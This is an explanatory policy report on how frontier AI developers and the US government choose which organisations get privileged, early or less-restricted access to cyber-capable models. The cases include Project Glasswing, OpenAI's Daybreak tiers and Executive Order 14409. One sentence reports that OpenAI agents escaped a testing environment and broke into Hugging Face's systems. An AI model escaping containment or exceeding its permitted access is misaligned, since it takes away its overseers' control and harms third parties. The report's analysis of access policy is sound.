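# Which institutions should receive privileged access to advanced AI, and on what criterion

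## What privileged access means and what a criterion must decide

Privileged access to AI is the use of a frontier model (a model at or near the highest general capability reached so far) on terms that most others do not get. The holder may have the model earlier than the public, with fewer safeguards, with more computing power, or with a view of its logs and inner workings. Developers and governments restrict access chiefly because a model that finds flaws in software helps intruders exploit them as much as it helps engineers repair them.

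When only a few organisations may use a model, someone must choose them. In June 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released its model GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers and did not name them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). OpenAI called them trusted partners, and the term is now used for any organisation that a developer or government gives access to a model before general release. An access criterion is the rule or reason for choosing these organisations over others, and it is often unpublished.

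Most privileged access so far has gone to technology companies, cyber defenders and specialist testers. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects the US government to tighten its control of frontier AI whatever anyone says, and therefore wants the legislature and third parties outside government to hold some of the resulting power. This raises the question of whether legislatures, courts, audit offices and inspectors general should have frontier models because they can lawfully check the executive. The executive here means the head of government or state and the departments, military and agencies under that person's direction. Separation-of-powers theory bears on this question, but we first need to define what it means to "have" a model.

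### From GPT-2 to the partner list

OpenAI tried an early form of privileged access in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that generates text. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the company published the smallest of four versions in February and held back the larger ones for fear that people would use them to produce fake news or impersonate others in email. It released the next two in May and August, and the largest in November. In the meantime, it gave four partners early access. Cornell University studied how susceptible people are to machine-written disinformation, a centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might misuse the model, the University of Oregon studied its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether statistical methods could detect its output. The partners signed non-commercial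 agreements for research use, worked through a secure interface, or did both.

A delay of this sort works only while the developer controls access to the model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI first offered the image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, but its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, leaked 12 days later.

Practice has changed a great deal since 2019, when OpenAI gave researchers at the four universities access to study its model while companies waited. In 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected firms access to Claude Mythos Preview as a working tool. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) notes that outside researchers had to use public models instead. The US government, which had no part in choosing OpenAI's partners in 2019, has had a formal role in the process since an executive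 order of June 2026.

### What the holder gets

Early access is the simplest form. The holder gets the model before its general release and loses the advantage once everyone else has it. That advantage can be real but short. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* cites findings from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, which judged that two Chinese models performed about as well on cyber tasks as US models released four to seven months earlier.

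Reduced safeguards are a privilege that need not expire. According to the Reuters report in TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model, but Anthropic designed Fable for the public and lifted some of the safeguards for Mythos. A member of the public may therefore use the same underlying model as a Mythos customer without having the same access.

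Computing budgets matter because a holder who can run a model longer, or in many copies at once, gets more work out of it. For auditors the resource divides further. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, treat three things as separate: access to the model's insides, data (the number of queries the auditor may make) and compute (in their experiments, the size of the neural network that the auditor trains to do the checking). They simulated three audits and varied all three resources:

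- To measure how differently a classifier treats two groups of people, the auditor gained more from data and compute than from a look inside.
- To catch a developer who passes off the model's response to one input as its response to another, the auditor needed the inside view above all.
- To detect lies by large language models, the auditor needed the first of the hidden layers (the model's intermediate calculations), and extra data and compute helped modestly.

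The first two audits used small classifiers that the researchers had trained themselves, so they can't be used to calculate exactly how many queries would substitute for deeper access to a frontier model. Still, the second result is a problem for any public body that must examine someone with a motive to mislead it, because more queries will not readily make up for a lack of access to the model's internals.

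In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of access for testing. Black-box access lets the tester send queries and read answers, grey-box access adds some internal signals, and white-box access opens the whole model and allows the tester to retrain it. They also consider how much time testers have and what background information the developer supplies. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the highest level on the paper's proposed scale is more than 20 business days. Testers sometimes need the safeguards off, because they can't measure the full extent of a model's abilities if it refuses to answer. A tester may therefore have a more dangerous version of the model than any paying customer, but permission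 to do far less with it.

An institution may also see records or internals without ever using the model. After OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers investigated. Goyal and colleagues report that they had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, that they could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report.

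These differences matter to a body that checks the executive. Suppose a developer lends a national audit office a new model for ten days so that its staff can test whether the model would help someone attack the power grid. The staff report their results and return the model. That same week, the defence ministry is using the model to draft procurement contracts that the office will later have to audit. The office has formally had access to a frontier model, but it cannot use the model to read those contracts.

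Even an institution that has permission to use a model for ordinary work may be unable to do so. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programmes that offer academics frontier AI. Nine stated who was eligible, but in eight or nine of them the public terms did not show clearly how an award winner could use the model as intended without the university's further approval. Lavinda calls this an authorization gap. A court or parliament with its own security and procurement rules could well face the same problem.

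### Access inside the companies

The first people with privileged access to a frontier model work for the company that built it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term for them, defining privileged access as an internal group's ability and permission to use a system before outsiders get it. The group may be the whole company, selected teams, a handful of leaders, or the chief executive alone. Other AI systems may also be users.

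Insiders may have several of these privileges at once. They can use a model before its release, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 for six months. They may also have access to research versions, not offered to the public, that comply with every request, including harmful ones. They have the company's computing clusters. Stix and colleagues add that an employee who could freely rewrite the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes whatever a user types, could tell the model always to act in that employee's own interest.

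It is hard to know how much of this happens, because companies publish little about internal use. Stix and colleagues concede that parts of their account are speculative, but their argument about incentives does not depend on those details. If a model can do the work of the company's own researchers, the company may earn more by keeping it in-house than by selling it, and would also deny competitors its use. A company that reasons this way may release its best systems late or never. The result would be exclusive access, in which only one person or small group can use a decisive capability. A list of outside partners would not prevent this, because the company would not offer them the model.

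### Who does the choosing

Three parties could choose who gets access: the developer, the executive branch, or the legislature by statute. In the United States, developers chose until the summer of 2026. Then CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that the administration had begun to decide which companies could have the newest models (reposted by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already complained when GPT-5.6 came out: "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

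Congress has not legislated on the matter but may do so after the November 2026 midterms, which gave Democrats majorities in both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and the White House's ties to industry, though the form of the effort is still unclear.

Several bodies in the US executive branch recur in the cases. The Department of Commerce controls exports and houses a small testing centre, CAISSI (until recently CAISI). The centre's budget is $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press report in La Nación, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The National Security Agency (NSA) is the signals-intelligence service, and the Office of the National Cyber Director is the White House's cyber-policy office. The Super Intelligence Force is an interagency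 group that President Trump announced in October 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). "Super intelligence" is now the administration's official term for AI.

Among the institutions that check the executive, Congress makes law and controls spending, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the executive on its behalf. The federal courts can order the executive to stop an action. Inspectors general work inside the agencies they examine. The GAO already works on AI, though with ordinary tools. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* describes how GAO investigators covertly tested four widely used chatbots in spring 2026.

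### The candidate criteria

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) is the most explicit published scheme for choosing which institutions get access. It proposes differential access, which means giving defenders better access to risky capabilities than likely attackers get. It grades organisations by how much others depend on them and how safely and competently they could use the model, and it also considers their ties to hostile countries. Some of the candidate criteria below come from this scheme, and the rest come from law and from worries about concentrated power.

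- By defensive value, access goes to organisations that can use the model to protect systems on which many others rely.
- By testing competence, it goes to those best able to find out what the model can do and how its safeguards fail.
- By ability to keep the model secure, it goes to those least likely to leak it, lose it to thieves or let their own staff misuse it.
- By nationality, it depends on the citizenship of the user or the home country of the organisation.
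- By legal mandate, it goes to bodies whose duties under a constitution or statute call for it.
- By power to constrain the executive, it goes to bodies that can lawfully investigate, block, reverse or punish what the executive does.
- By prevention of exclusive access, it goes to whoever must have the model so that no person or small group holds a decisive capability alone.

Some of these are easy to confuse. A tax authority has a legal mandate but does not constrain a president. Preventing exclusive access depends on who holds access overall, so including a rival company might serve that purpose as well as including a court. Nationality can refer to a person's citizenship or to where an organization is based. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, whereas OpenAI's preview two weeks later went to partners based in the United States and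 included their overseas employees, according to The New Indian Express' *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only*.

Comparing selections this different requires knowing five things about each: who chose, what criterion they stated, who was left out, what form of access those selected received, and what recourse those left out had.

Even the first can be unclear. In a statement quoted in The National's *OpenAI acquiesces to White House AI worries about GPT 5.6* (2026), OpenAI wrote only that its partners' participation "has been shared with the government", while according to the Los Angeles Times report, the administration approves the partners. There may be no stated criterion. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes companies eager to join the trusted-partner programme and confusion about it outside the administration, and Tucker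 (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, found that many details of the government's process were still confidential.

Recourse has changed most since 2019. Anyone with the skill could then build a substitute for GPT-2, and students at Brown University built and published one. When the government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's models in June 2026, at least 100 executives, security experts and academics wrote to the Commerce Secretary and the National Cyber Director. The controls ended on 30 June, but it is unclear whether the letter had anything to do with it. Anthropic has separately gone to court over the government's exclusion of its products from federal use. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that one court permanently blocked a key designation against the company and an appeals court upheld another. Anthropic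 had a formal decision to challenge, but it is hard to see what a company missing from the partner list could bring before a judge while the criterion remains unpublished.

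## Developers choose cyber defenders: Project Glasswing and OpenAI's vetted access

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, but declined to release it to the public. According to Fortune (2026), it was the first model Anthropic had openly judged too risky for general release. The risk came from its skill at finding flaws in software. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* gives two of Anthropic's examples: a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD, and a 17-year-old bug in FreeBSD that Mythos found, exploited and documented without human help.

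Anthropic gave two reasons for holding the model back. The first, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026), was that Mythos might power cyberattacks unless software makers could first test it against their own products. An attacker needs only one flaw, while the maker has to find it, write and test a patch, and get users to install it. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) added the second reason, that no company had yet built safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing a model like this. The first reason could stop applying before the second, since patches might arrive long before adequate safeguards do.

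Some security specialists doubted how special the model was. Bruce Schneier called the launch "very much a PR play", though he also thought people were right to panic about what it implied. Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect the FreeBSD bug. Recognising a bug that has already been announced is easier than finding it, so Fort's result doesn't show that the smaller models could have replaced Mythos, but it does suggest that attackers without Mythos were not helpless.

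### How Project Glasswing worked

Anthropic gave a group of organisations access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists the launch partners as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, bringing the total to roughly 50. They joined by invitation and could use the model only for defensive security work.

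Partners paid $25 per million tokens of input to the model and $125 per million tokens of output. A token is a fragment of text about the length of a short word. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits towards these bills, or about $2 million each if 50 organisations shared the full amount equally. It also promised to donate $4 million to groups that work on the security of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

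On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it would admit about 150 more organisations, based in more than 15 countries. The White House had opposed a smaller expansion in April, and later in June a US export-control directive interrupted access to a newer model, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the new group covers industries mostly missing from the first, such as power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Many of the new members are vendors whose code other organisations rely on. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model, but the announcement does not list them. The requirements matter because people have already gained access without permission. The Next Web reports that a few members of a private online forum got into Mythos this way on the day of the launch.

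The June announcement also contains the closest thing to a published access criterion. Anthropic wrote that the partners have in common that a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is almost purely a criterion of defensive value. But Anthropic did not give estimates for individual partners or explain how it reached the overall figure. Because that figure applies only to "most" partners, some must have been admitted with a lower one.

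### What the ten thousand flaws show

By 22 May, according to Anthropic, Glasswing partners had used Mythos to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Outsiders can't yet check most of these, because software companies usually wait 90 days before disclosing a new flaw so that attackers don't learn about it before users have a fix. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, reported finding 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla reported that, while testing Mythos, it found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model.

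Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and its results better show how far such counts shrink when people check them. Mythos rated 6,202 of the possible flaws it found as high or critical in severity. Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, examined 1,752 of these. They judged that 1,587 were real and that 1,094, or 62.4% of those examined, were as severe as Mythos had rated them. If the rest are similar, about 3,900 of the 6,202 are real and as severe as rated.

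Repairs took longer. Anthropic had reported 530 severe flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75. Anthropic points out that most of the 90-day period still lay ahead and that some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. But it concedes that the maintainers are overloaded, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly.

The 10,000 flaws show that Anthropic's partners had a great deal to fix, but they don't prove that Anthropic chose its partners well, because there is no comparison group. Fifty suppliers of hospital software might also have found thousands of flaws with the model, but nobody gave it to them. The count also depends on how much code an organisation owns, so any group of giant software companies would have found many.

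The patching figures are better evidence. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a tool for its business customers, those customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic thinks they were faster than the open-source maintainers largely because they were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. That is a good reason to prefer partners who can repair what they find, as most of the launch partners can. However, the Claude Security customers were using Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale, so defenders can evidently do a lot of this work without privileged access.

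### OpenAI checks identities instead

OpenAI took a different approach. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme began in February with automated identity checks for individuals and more permissive models for a limited set of organisations. On 14 April, a week after the Glasswing launch, OpenAI announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it would extend the programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of security teams, with higher tiers for those willing to prove more about themselves. Users at the lower tiers got existing models that refused fewer security requests. Those at the highest tier could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less and to analyse compiled programs without seeing their source code.

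OpenAI argued that the danger depends on the user as well as the model, so a company can check who is asking and monitor what they do instead of drawing up a short list of worthy institutions. OpenAI did not think it right to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

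The contrast was smaller in practice. OpenAI first gave GPT-5.4-Cyber only to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, and was not yet offering it to US government agencies. GPT-5.4-Cyber was also worse than Mythos at finding flaws, according to The Next Web, so admitting more people was less risky for OpenAI than it would have been for Anthropic. Some of the apparent disagreement over the access criterion may come from this difference between the models.

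In May, OpenAI put its cyber work under a new programme, Daybreak. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI's answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* describes it as more open than Anthropic's programme but still carefully gated. In August, OpenAI divided access to Daybreak into two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers general models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, without the filters that block many security requests. Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for security work, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber.

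The two tiers give users very different capabilities. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of how often each model completed advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or getting past a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, on the Red tier, completed 95.0%. Knowing that OpenAI has vetted thousands of defenders is therefore of little use without knowing how many of them are on the Red tier.

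OpenAI controls access to both tiers through identity verification, account security, monitoring, restrictions on use and legal attestations. From 1 September, individual users also had to log in with a physical security key. Most of these conditions test whether the user is genuine and careful, rather than how many people depend on the user's software, which is Anthropic's main criterion.

That changed in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI placed at the "critical" level for cyber capability. A model at this level can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI released Astra first to a limited set of Daybreak organisations and promised it to paying customers within days. Users complained about the wait, and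 Sam Altman apologised, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.

The version of the model for general release will review code for security and write patches, but it refuses to write a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program that demonstrates that a flaw is real (Campus Technology, *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold*, 2026). OpenAI at first limited the advanced cyber work to a group of testers, with access through Daybreak Blue to follow. It thus started as Anthropic had with Mythos, by giving a model it considered similarly dangerous to a small group of its own choosing. Anthropic, meanwhile, was moving towards wider access. In June, it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, and it planned to extend Mythos-class abilities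 through a verification programme for specific defensive tasks.

### Complaints about rules and secrecy

Neither company publishes enough for an excluded organisation to learn why it was left out. The Next Web complained that a private company decided by itself which organisations Glasswing would include. Anthropic published its figure of 100 million people two months after choosing the first partners, and the figure describes those partners without setting a threshold that others could try to meet. OpenAI promises "clear, objective criteria", and its identity check comes fairly close to that. But according to OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network*, companies that want to build Daybreak into their own products fill in an interest form, and OpenAI contacts them if it considers their work "a good fit". When the Red tier opened, The Next Web objected that OpenAI's safety framework governs how capable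 a model may be but not who may use it.

Bloomberg Government's editorial *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026) defended Anthropic's conduct as public-spirited, since the company had withheld the model, published a detailed account of it, briefed the government and helped key companies to patch their software. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks Anthropic should have released Mythos to everybody, but it doesn't answer the complaint about rules. The emergency may excuse a hurried choice of 50 organisations in April, but by June Anthropic had had two months to write down how it would choose the next 150. There is a case for keeping the security checks secret, because an impostor could use a full description of them to prepare a convincing application, but that reason doesn't apply to the method for deciding whose software matters most.

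Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, wrote to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that Glasswing partners had signed non-disclosure agreements that stopped them from warning others about the flaws they found. He complained that Anthropic had left many organisations with flaws of their own out of the project, and he asked it to let partners share their findings with trusted companies in their industries, so that a large hospital with Mythos, for instance, could warn smaller hospitals that run similar software. He made the same request of OpenAI for members of its trusted-access programme.

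Anthropic replied that there had never been a specific Glasswing non-disclosure agreement. Its spokesperson said, in a statement Gizmodo also reported, that the partners themselves had asked for confidentiality protections at the outset. Anthropic nevertheless began telling partners that they could generally disclose their involvement and share findings, tools and code at their own discretion. On 18 May, Gottheimer said that Anthropic had "done the right thing" and urged other companies to follow (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, press release, *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns*, 2026).

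This dispute affects the case for Glasswing, which is that a dangerous model should go to Microsoft and not to a small hospital because Microsoft's repairs protect the hospital too. Some of that protection survives complete secrecy, because the hospital gets the patch even if it never hears about the flaw. But patches take time, and some systems can't be taken offline to install them. Until the patch is installed, a warning may be the only help the hospital gets, and the partner who knows about the flaw has to be free to give one.

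### The differential-access framework

Glasswing resembles the "rapid response force" proposed in *Asymmetry by Design*, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, had published the year before. Under that proposal, AI developers would work with a small, trusted group of companies to find and patch flaws. Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon, who worked on the paper, later pointed out that Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, all on their list of possible members, had become Glasswing partners, though this doesn't show that Anthropic took the idea from them.

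Under the institute's framework, the developer first rates the model on a scale from the UK's AI Security Institute, which runs from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced nation-state). The rating is the model's highest score on any kind of task, so a model that scores 2 on one kind and 5 on another is rated 5. The scale measures skill rather than danger because it is much harder to predict how an attacker would use the model, or at what cost. A developer can lower the rating by adding safeguards.

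Next, the developer sets a specific goal, because one as broad as "reduce flaws in open-source software" would justify giving access to almost anyone. If the goal is to catch flaws while programmers are still writing the code, the natural candidates are the programmers and the companies that make their tools. Security researchers are a better choice for cleaning up old code.

The developer then grades each candidate on criticality, which is how much others depend on it, and on maturity, which covers its own security, compliance record and technical staff. An organisation that scores high on both is a "keystone defender". One that is critical but immature, like many power and water companies, is a "low-maturity critical actor". One that is mature but less critical, such as an independent security researcher, is a "force multiplier".

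With these ratings, the developer chooses one of three approaches:

- **Promote access**, for lower-risk models. The developer offers the model widely and may subsidise the defenders it most wants to reach.
- **Manage access**, for models of medium or higher risk. The developer sorts users into tiers, verifies who they are and monitors what they do. The best-protected and most important defenders get the fewest restrictions.
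- **Deny by default**, for the highest-risk models, such as one that would give a criminal gang the abilities of a nation-state. Only a few defenders get in. In a stricter version, the developer or a government keeps the model and uses it to test other organisations' systems for them.

The last step is to put the decision into effect through policies, such as early access and technical support, and technical controls, such as login checks and limits on use. In general, the more capable the model, the more mature a defender must be to get it. Under this scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber is managed access. Glasswing is closer to denial by default, and OpenAI treated Astra's strongest cyber features in much the same way.

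### Three applicants

Suppose the maker of a popular operating system, a rural hospital and the office that runs a legislature's computers all apply for access. The framework does not discuss these cases, but its criteria suggest the following answers.

| Applicant | Lower-risk model | Medium-risk model | Highest-risk model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system maker | Open access | Top tier, few safeguards | Among the few admitted |
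| Rural hospital | Open access, perhaps at a discount | Public version, with help from a security company that has more | No direct access; others fix or test its systems |
| Legislature's IT office | Open access | Public or middle tier, depending on its own security | Probably no direct access |

Microsoft, the operating-system maker, is the easy case for access. It far exceeds the 100-million mark in Anthropic's criterion. Its software runs on more than 1.4 billion active devices, so one repair to Windows protects an enormous number of people. The company also has engineers who can write the repair and a security team to guard the model.

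The hospital is a harder case. It is vital to the people nearby, and criminals often attack hospitals, but hardly anyone else depends on its software. It may also have nobody who could run a frontier model on its network without switching off something that a patient needs. The framework would instead give the model to the companies that supply and protect hospitals. That is sensible, since a supplier that fixes its product fixes it for every hospital that uses it. But the hospital has to be able to pay the supplier, and the supplier won't find the hospital's own weaknesses, such as a badly configured login or an old machine that no one has updated, by checking its product's code. An OpenAI identity check would not solve this either, because the hospital's one IT technician could probably pass it but would have no time to use the model.

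The legislature's IT office seems a stronger candidate. It may have a competent security team, and foreign spies have good reason to break into its email. Lawmaking is also arguably an essential service, which would raise the office's criticality score. If the office got the model, it could look for flaws in the legislature's network. But it couldn't hand the model to a committee that wants to examine the defence ministry's spending, because that isn't defensive cyber work, and both Glasswing and Daybreak restrict what users may do.

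The argument that gained the office access also has nothing to do with the legislature's power over the executive. The same argument could apply to a national land registry, since a great many people would suffer if it lost its records. The powers to subpoena a minister or refuse a budget don't count under this criterion. That is not a fault in a cybersecurity framework, but anyone who wants legislatures to have frontier models so that they can check the executive will need to argue for it separately.

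The framework treats the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as keystone defenders. All three belong to the executive, where governments put their cyber agencies. A developer who chooses public bodies by defensive value will therefore tend to strengthen the executive more than the institutions that check it, without intending to.

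### The defenders left behind

The strongest criticism of these programmes on their own terms comes from Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), who helped to design the framework. In *Beyond Glasswing*, they argue that restricted access only gives defenders more time. They estimate that openly available models have tended to trail the best by about eight months, and Anthropic itself expected many rivals to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months. The delay will not have helped hospitals, utilities and ports unless they are better defended by then. Ee and Kraprayoon call these "trailing-edge organizations", which hold sensitive data or run essential systems but underinvest in security. Until now they have managed partly because there were too few skilled attackers to target them all.

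Ee and Kraprayoon's remedy has three parts. Someone first has to decide which defenders most need help, based on how many others they serve or how much damage an attack on them would do. Engineers then have to turn the model into tools that work inside a water plant or a hospital, and test the tools on simulated copies of those systems before anyone relies on them. Finally, people have to install the tools on site, because the organisations with the weakest security are the least able to do it themselves. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to pay for much of this, and cite a US health-research programme that is spending more than $40 million on tools to find and patch flaws in hospital systems.

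A simple model shows why the market may not do it. Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic commitments shape collective cybersecurity under AI inequality*, treat attackers and defenders as players in a game who copy whoever is doing well. When an attack comes, it pays to have a defence only if

*p* × (*b* + *w*) > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the defence works, *b* is the benefit of avoiding a breach, *w* is the value of what the defender would otherwise lose, and *c* is the cost of the defence. If a tool stops half of all attacks, it is worth buying only if it costs less than half of what is at stake. When strong defence was expensive in their simulations, most defenders settled for weak defence and the attacks continued. The researchers then added a small group who always bought the strong defence. This helped, but not enough to make the population secure. They got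 much better results when they also subsidised that group.

Anthropic's usage credits resemble that subsidy, but the subsidy works in the simulation because other defenders can copy the strong ones. A hospital outside Glasswing can't copy what Microsoft does with Mythos because it can't get Mythos. The simulation's results also depend on payoffs the researchers chose, so they show how a subsidy might work but don't measure what Glasswing's credits achieved.

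Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, find five gaps in the two companies' programmes. The first is cost. They estimate that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, and a defender with many systems to watch may do better with something cheaper. They also think that access alone rarely improves anyone's defences, that the companies can't see the threats that intelligence agencies see, and that hospitals and utilities often can't shut down to install patches. Lastly, a model that only a few organisations hold is worth stealing, and each new partner is another place to steal it from. Anthropic could reach more of the neglected defenders by admitting them directly, but that would increase the risk of theft, because they are also the ones most likely to let the model leak.

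Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt propose that the US government fill these gaps. The White House's cyber office and the National Security Council would lead a task force to decide where advanced models are most needed. The White House budget office would help negotiate access agreements with the developers for current and future models, and CISA and the National Security Agency would lead a programme of automated security tests on federal networks. One of their reasons, which is hard to dispute, is that some federal software exists nowhere else and no company will fix it unless the government arranges it. Their plan would do more for hospitals and utilities than Glasswing does. But every federal body they give a task to belongs to the executive, so the plan would also give the executive a large say in who gets the next model.

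## The US executive takes first access and a say over who comes next

The US executive first got regular access to unreleased models by testing them. In August 2024, under President Biden, a new unit of the Commerce Department announced research and testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Trump administration later renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and renegotiated both agreements to suit its priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

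CAISI's testers receive models before the public does, often with safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI. By May they had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. A developer that gives a model to the Commerce Department may therefore also be showing it to the security agencies.

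The agreements give CAISI deep access, but only for evaluation, research and the exchange of information. The announcement gives CAISI no part in deciding which companies get a model next. The White House was by then working on an order that would cover both the government's access and the choice of which companies come next. A person familiar with it told Axios' *AI+ Government* that, shortly after posting the announcement, CAISI was instructed to take it down.

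The Pentagon also wanted models for its own work, with as few restrictions as possible, and it clashed with Anthropic over this in early 2026. *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the Pentagon believed it needed the most capable models without guardrails to stay ahead of competitors, while Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, warned of mass domestic surveillance and of weapons that would choose whom to kill on their own. The administration designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", and the company went to court, with mixed results so far. *Policy gap threatening Pentagon AI innovation pipeline* (2026), an opinion article in DefenseScoop, suggested that other companies could take the designation as a warning to cooperate on the government's terms. It also criticized Congress for setting no statutory limits on military AI, which left policy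 resting largely on general guidance from the Pentagon.

That dispute was about what the government may do with a model, and it doesn't settle who should get early access. But other developers could see what they might lose by refusing the executive. After the dispute, the White House made all the voluntary arrangements described below.

In April, the White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to let more organisations use Mythos Preview, although no published order yet gave it a role in such decisions. An order gave it that role on 2 June, the day Anthropic announced its larger expansion of Glasswing.

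### The order of 2 June

President Trump nearly signed the order in late May, but the White House abruptly postponed the signing after it had already invited top AI executives (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The June version was almost identical. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, finds two notable differences, both in the part on frontier models. The May draft let the government have a model for up to 90 days before other trusted partners, while the final version allows up to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14. The final version also adds the Secretary of Commerce to the list of officials to consult.

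Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), defines a "covered frontier model" as one whose advanced cyber capabilities reach a threshold that officials set through a classified benchmarking process. The Director of the NSA decides whether a model is covered, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and officials from the Department of War. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, stresses that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST.

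The order sets no numerical threshold that a developer could check its own model against. Its definition is also narrower than the phrase "frontier model" suggests. As worded, it would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a dangerous pathogen.

Officials had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered one;
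- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to select the trusted partners that get early access.

The 30 days run until the partners get the model, and the public may have to wait longer. The government gets access first and helps choose who gets it next. Under the order, the purpose of that choice is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. This is roughly Project Glasswing's criterion of defensive value, but the order includes no way to measure that value and no rule for ranking applicants.

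The Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through CISA) lead the work. They must consult the White House chief of staff, the science adviser and the Secretary of Commerce. The order does not name CAISI, even though CAISI's testers had more experience with this work than most people in government. The order reaches them only through the director of NIST.

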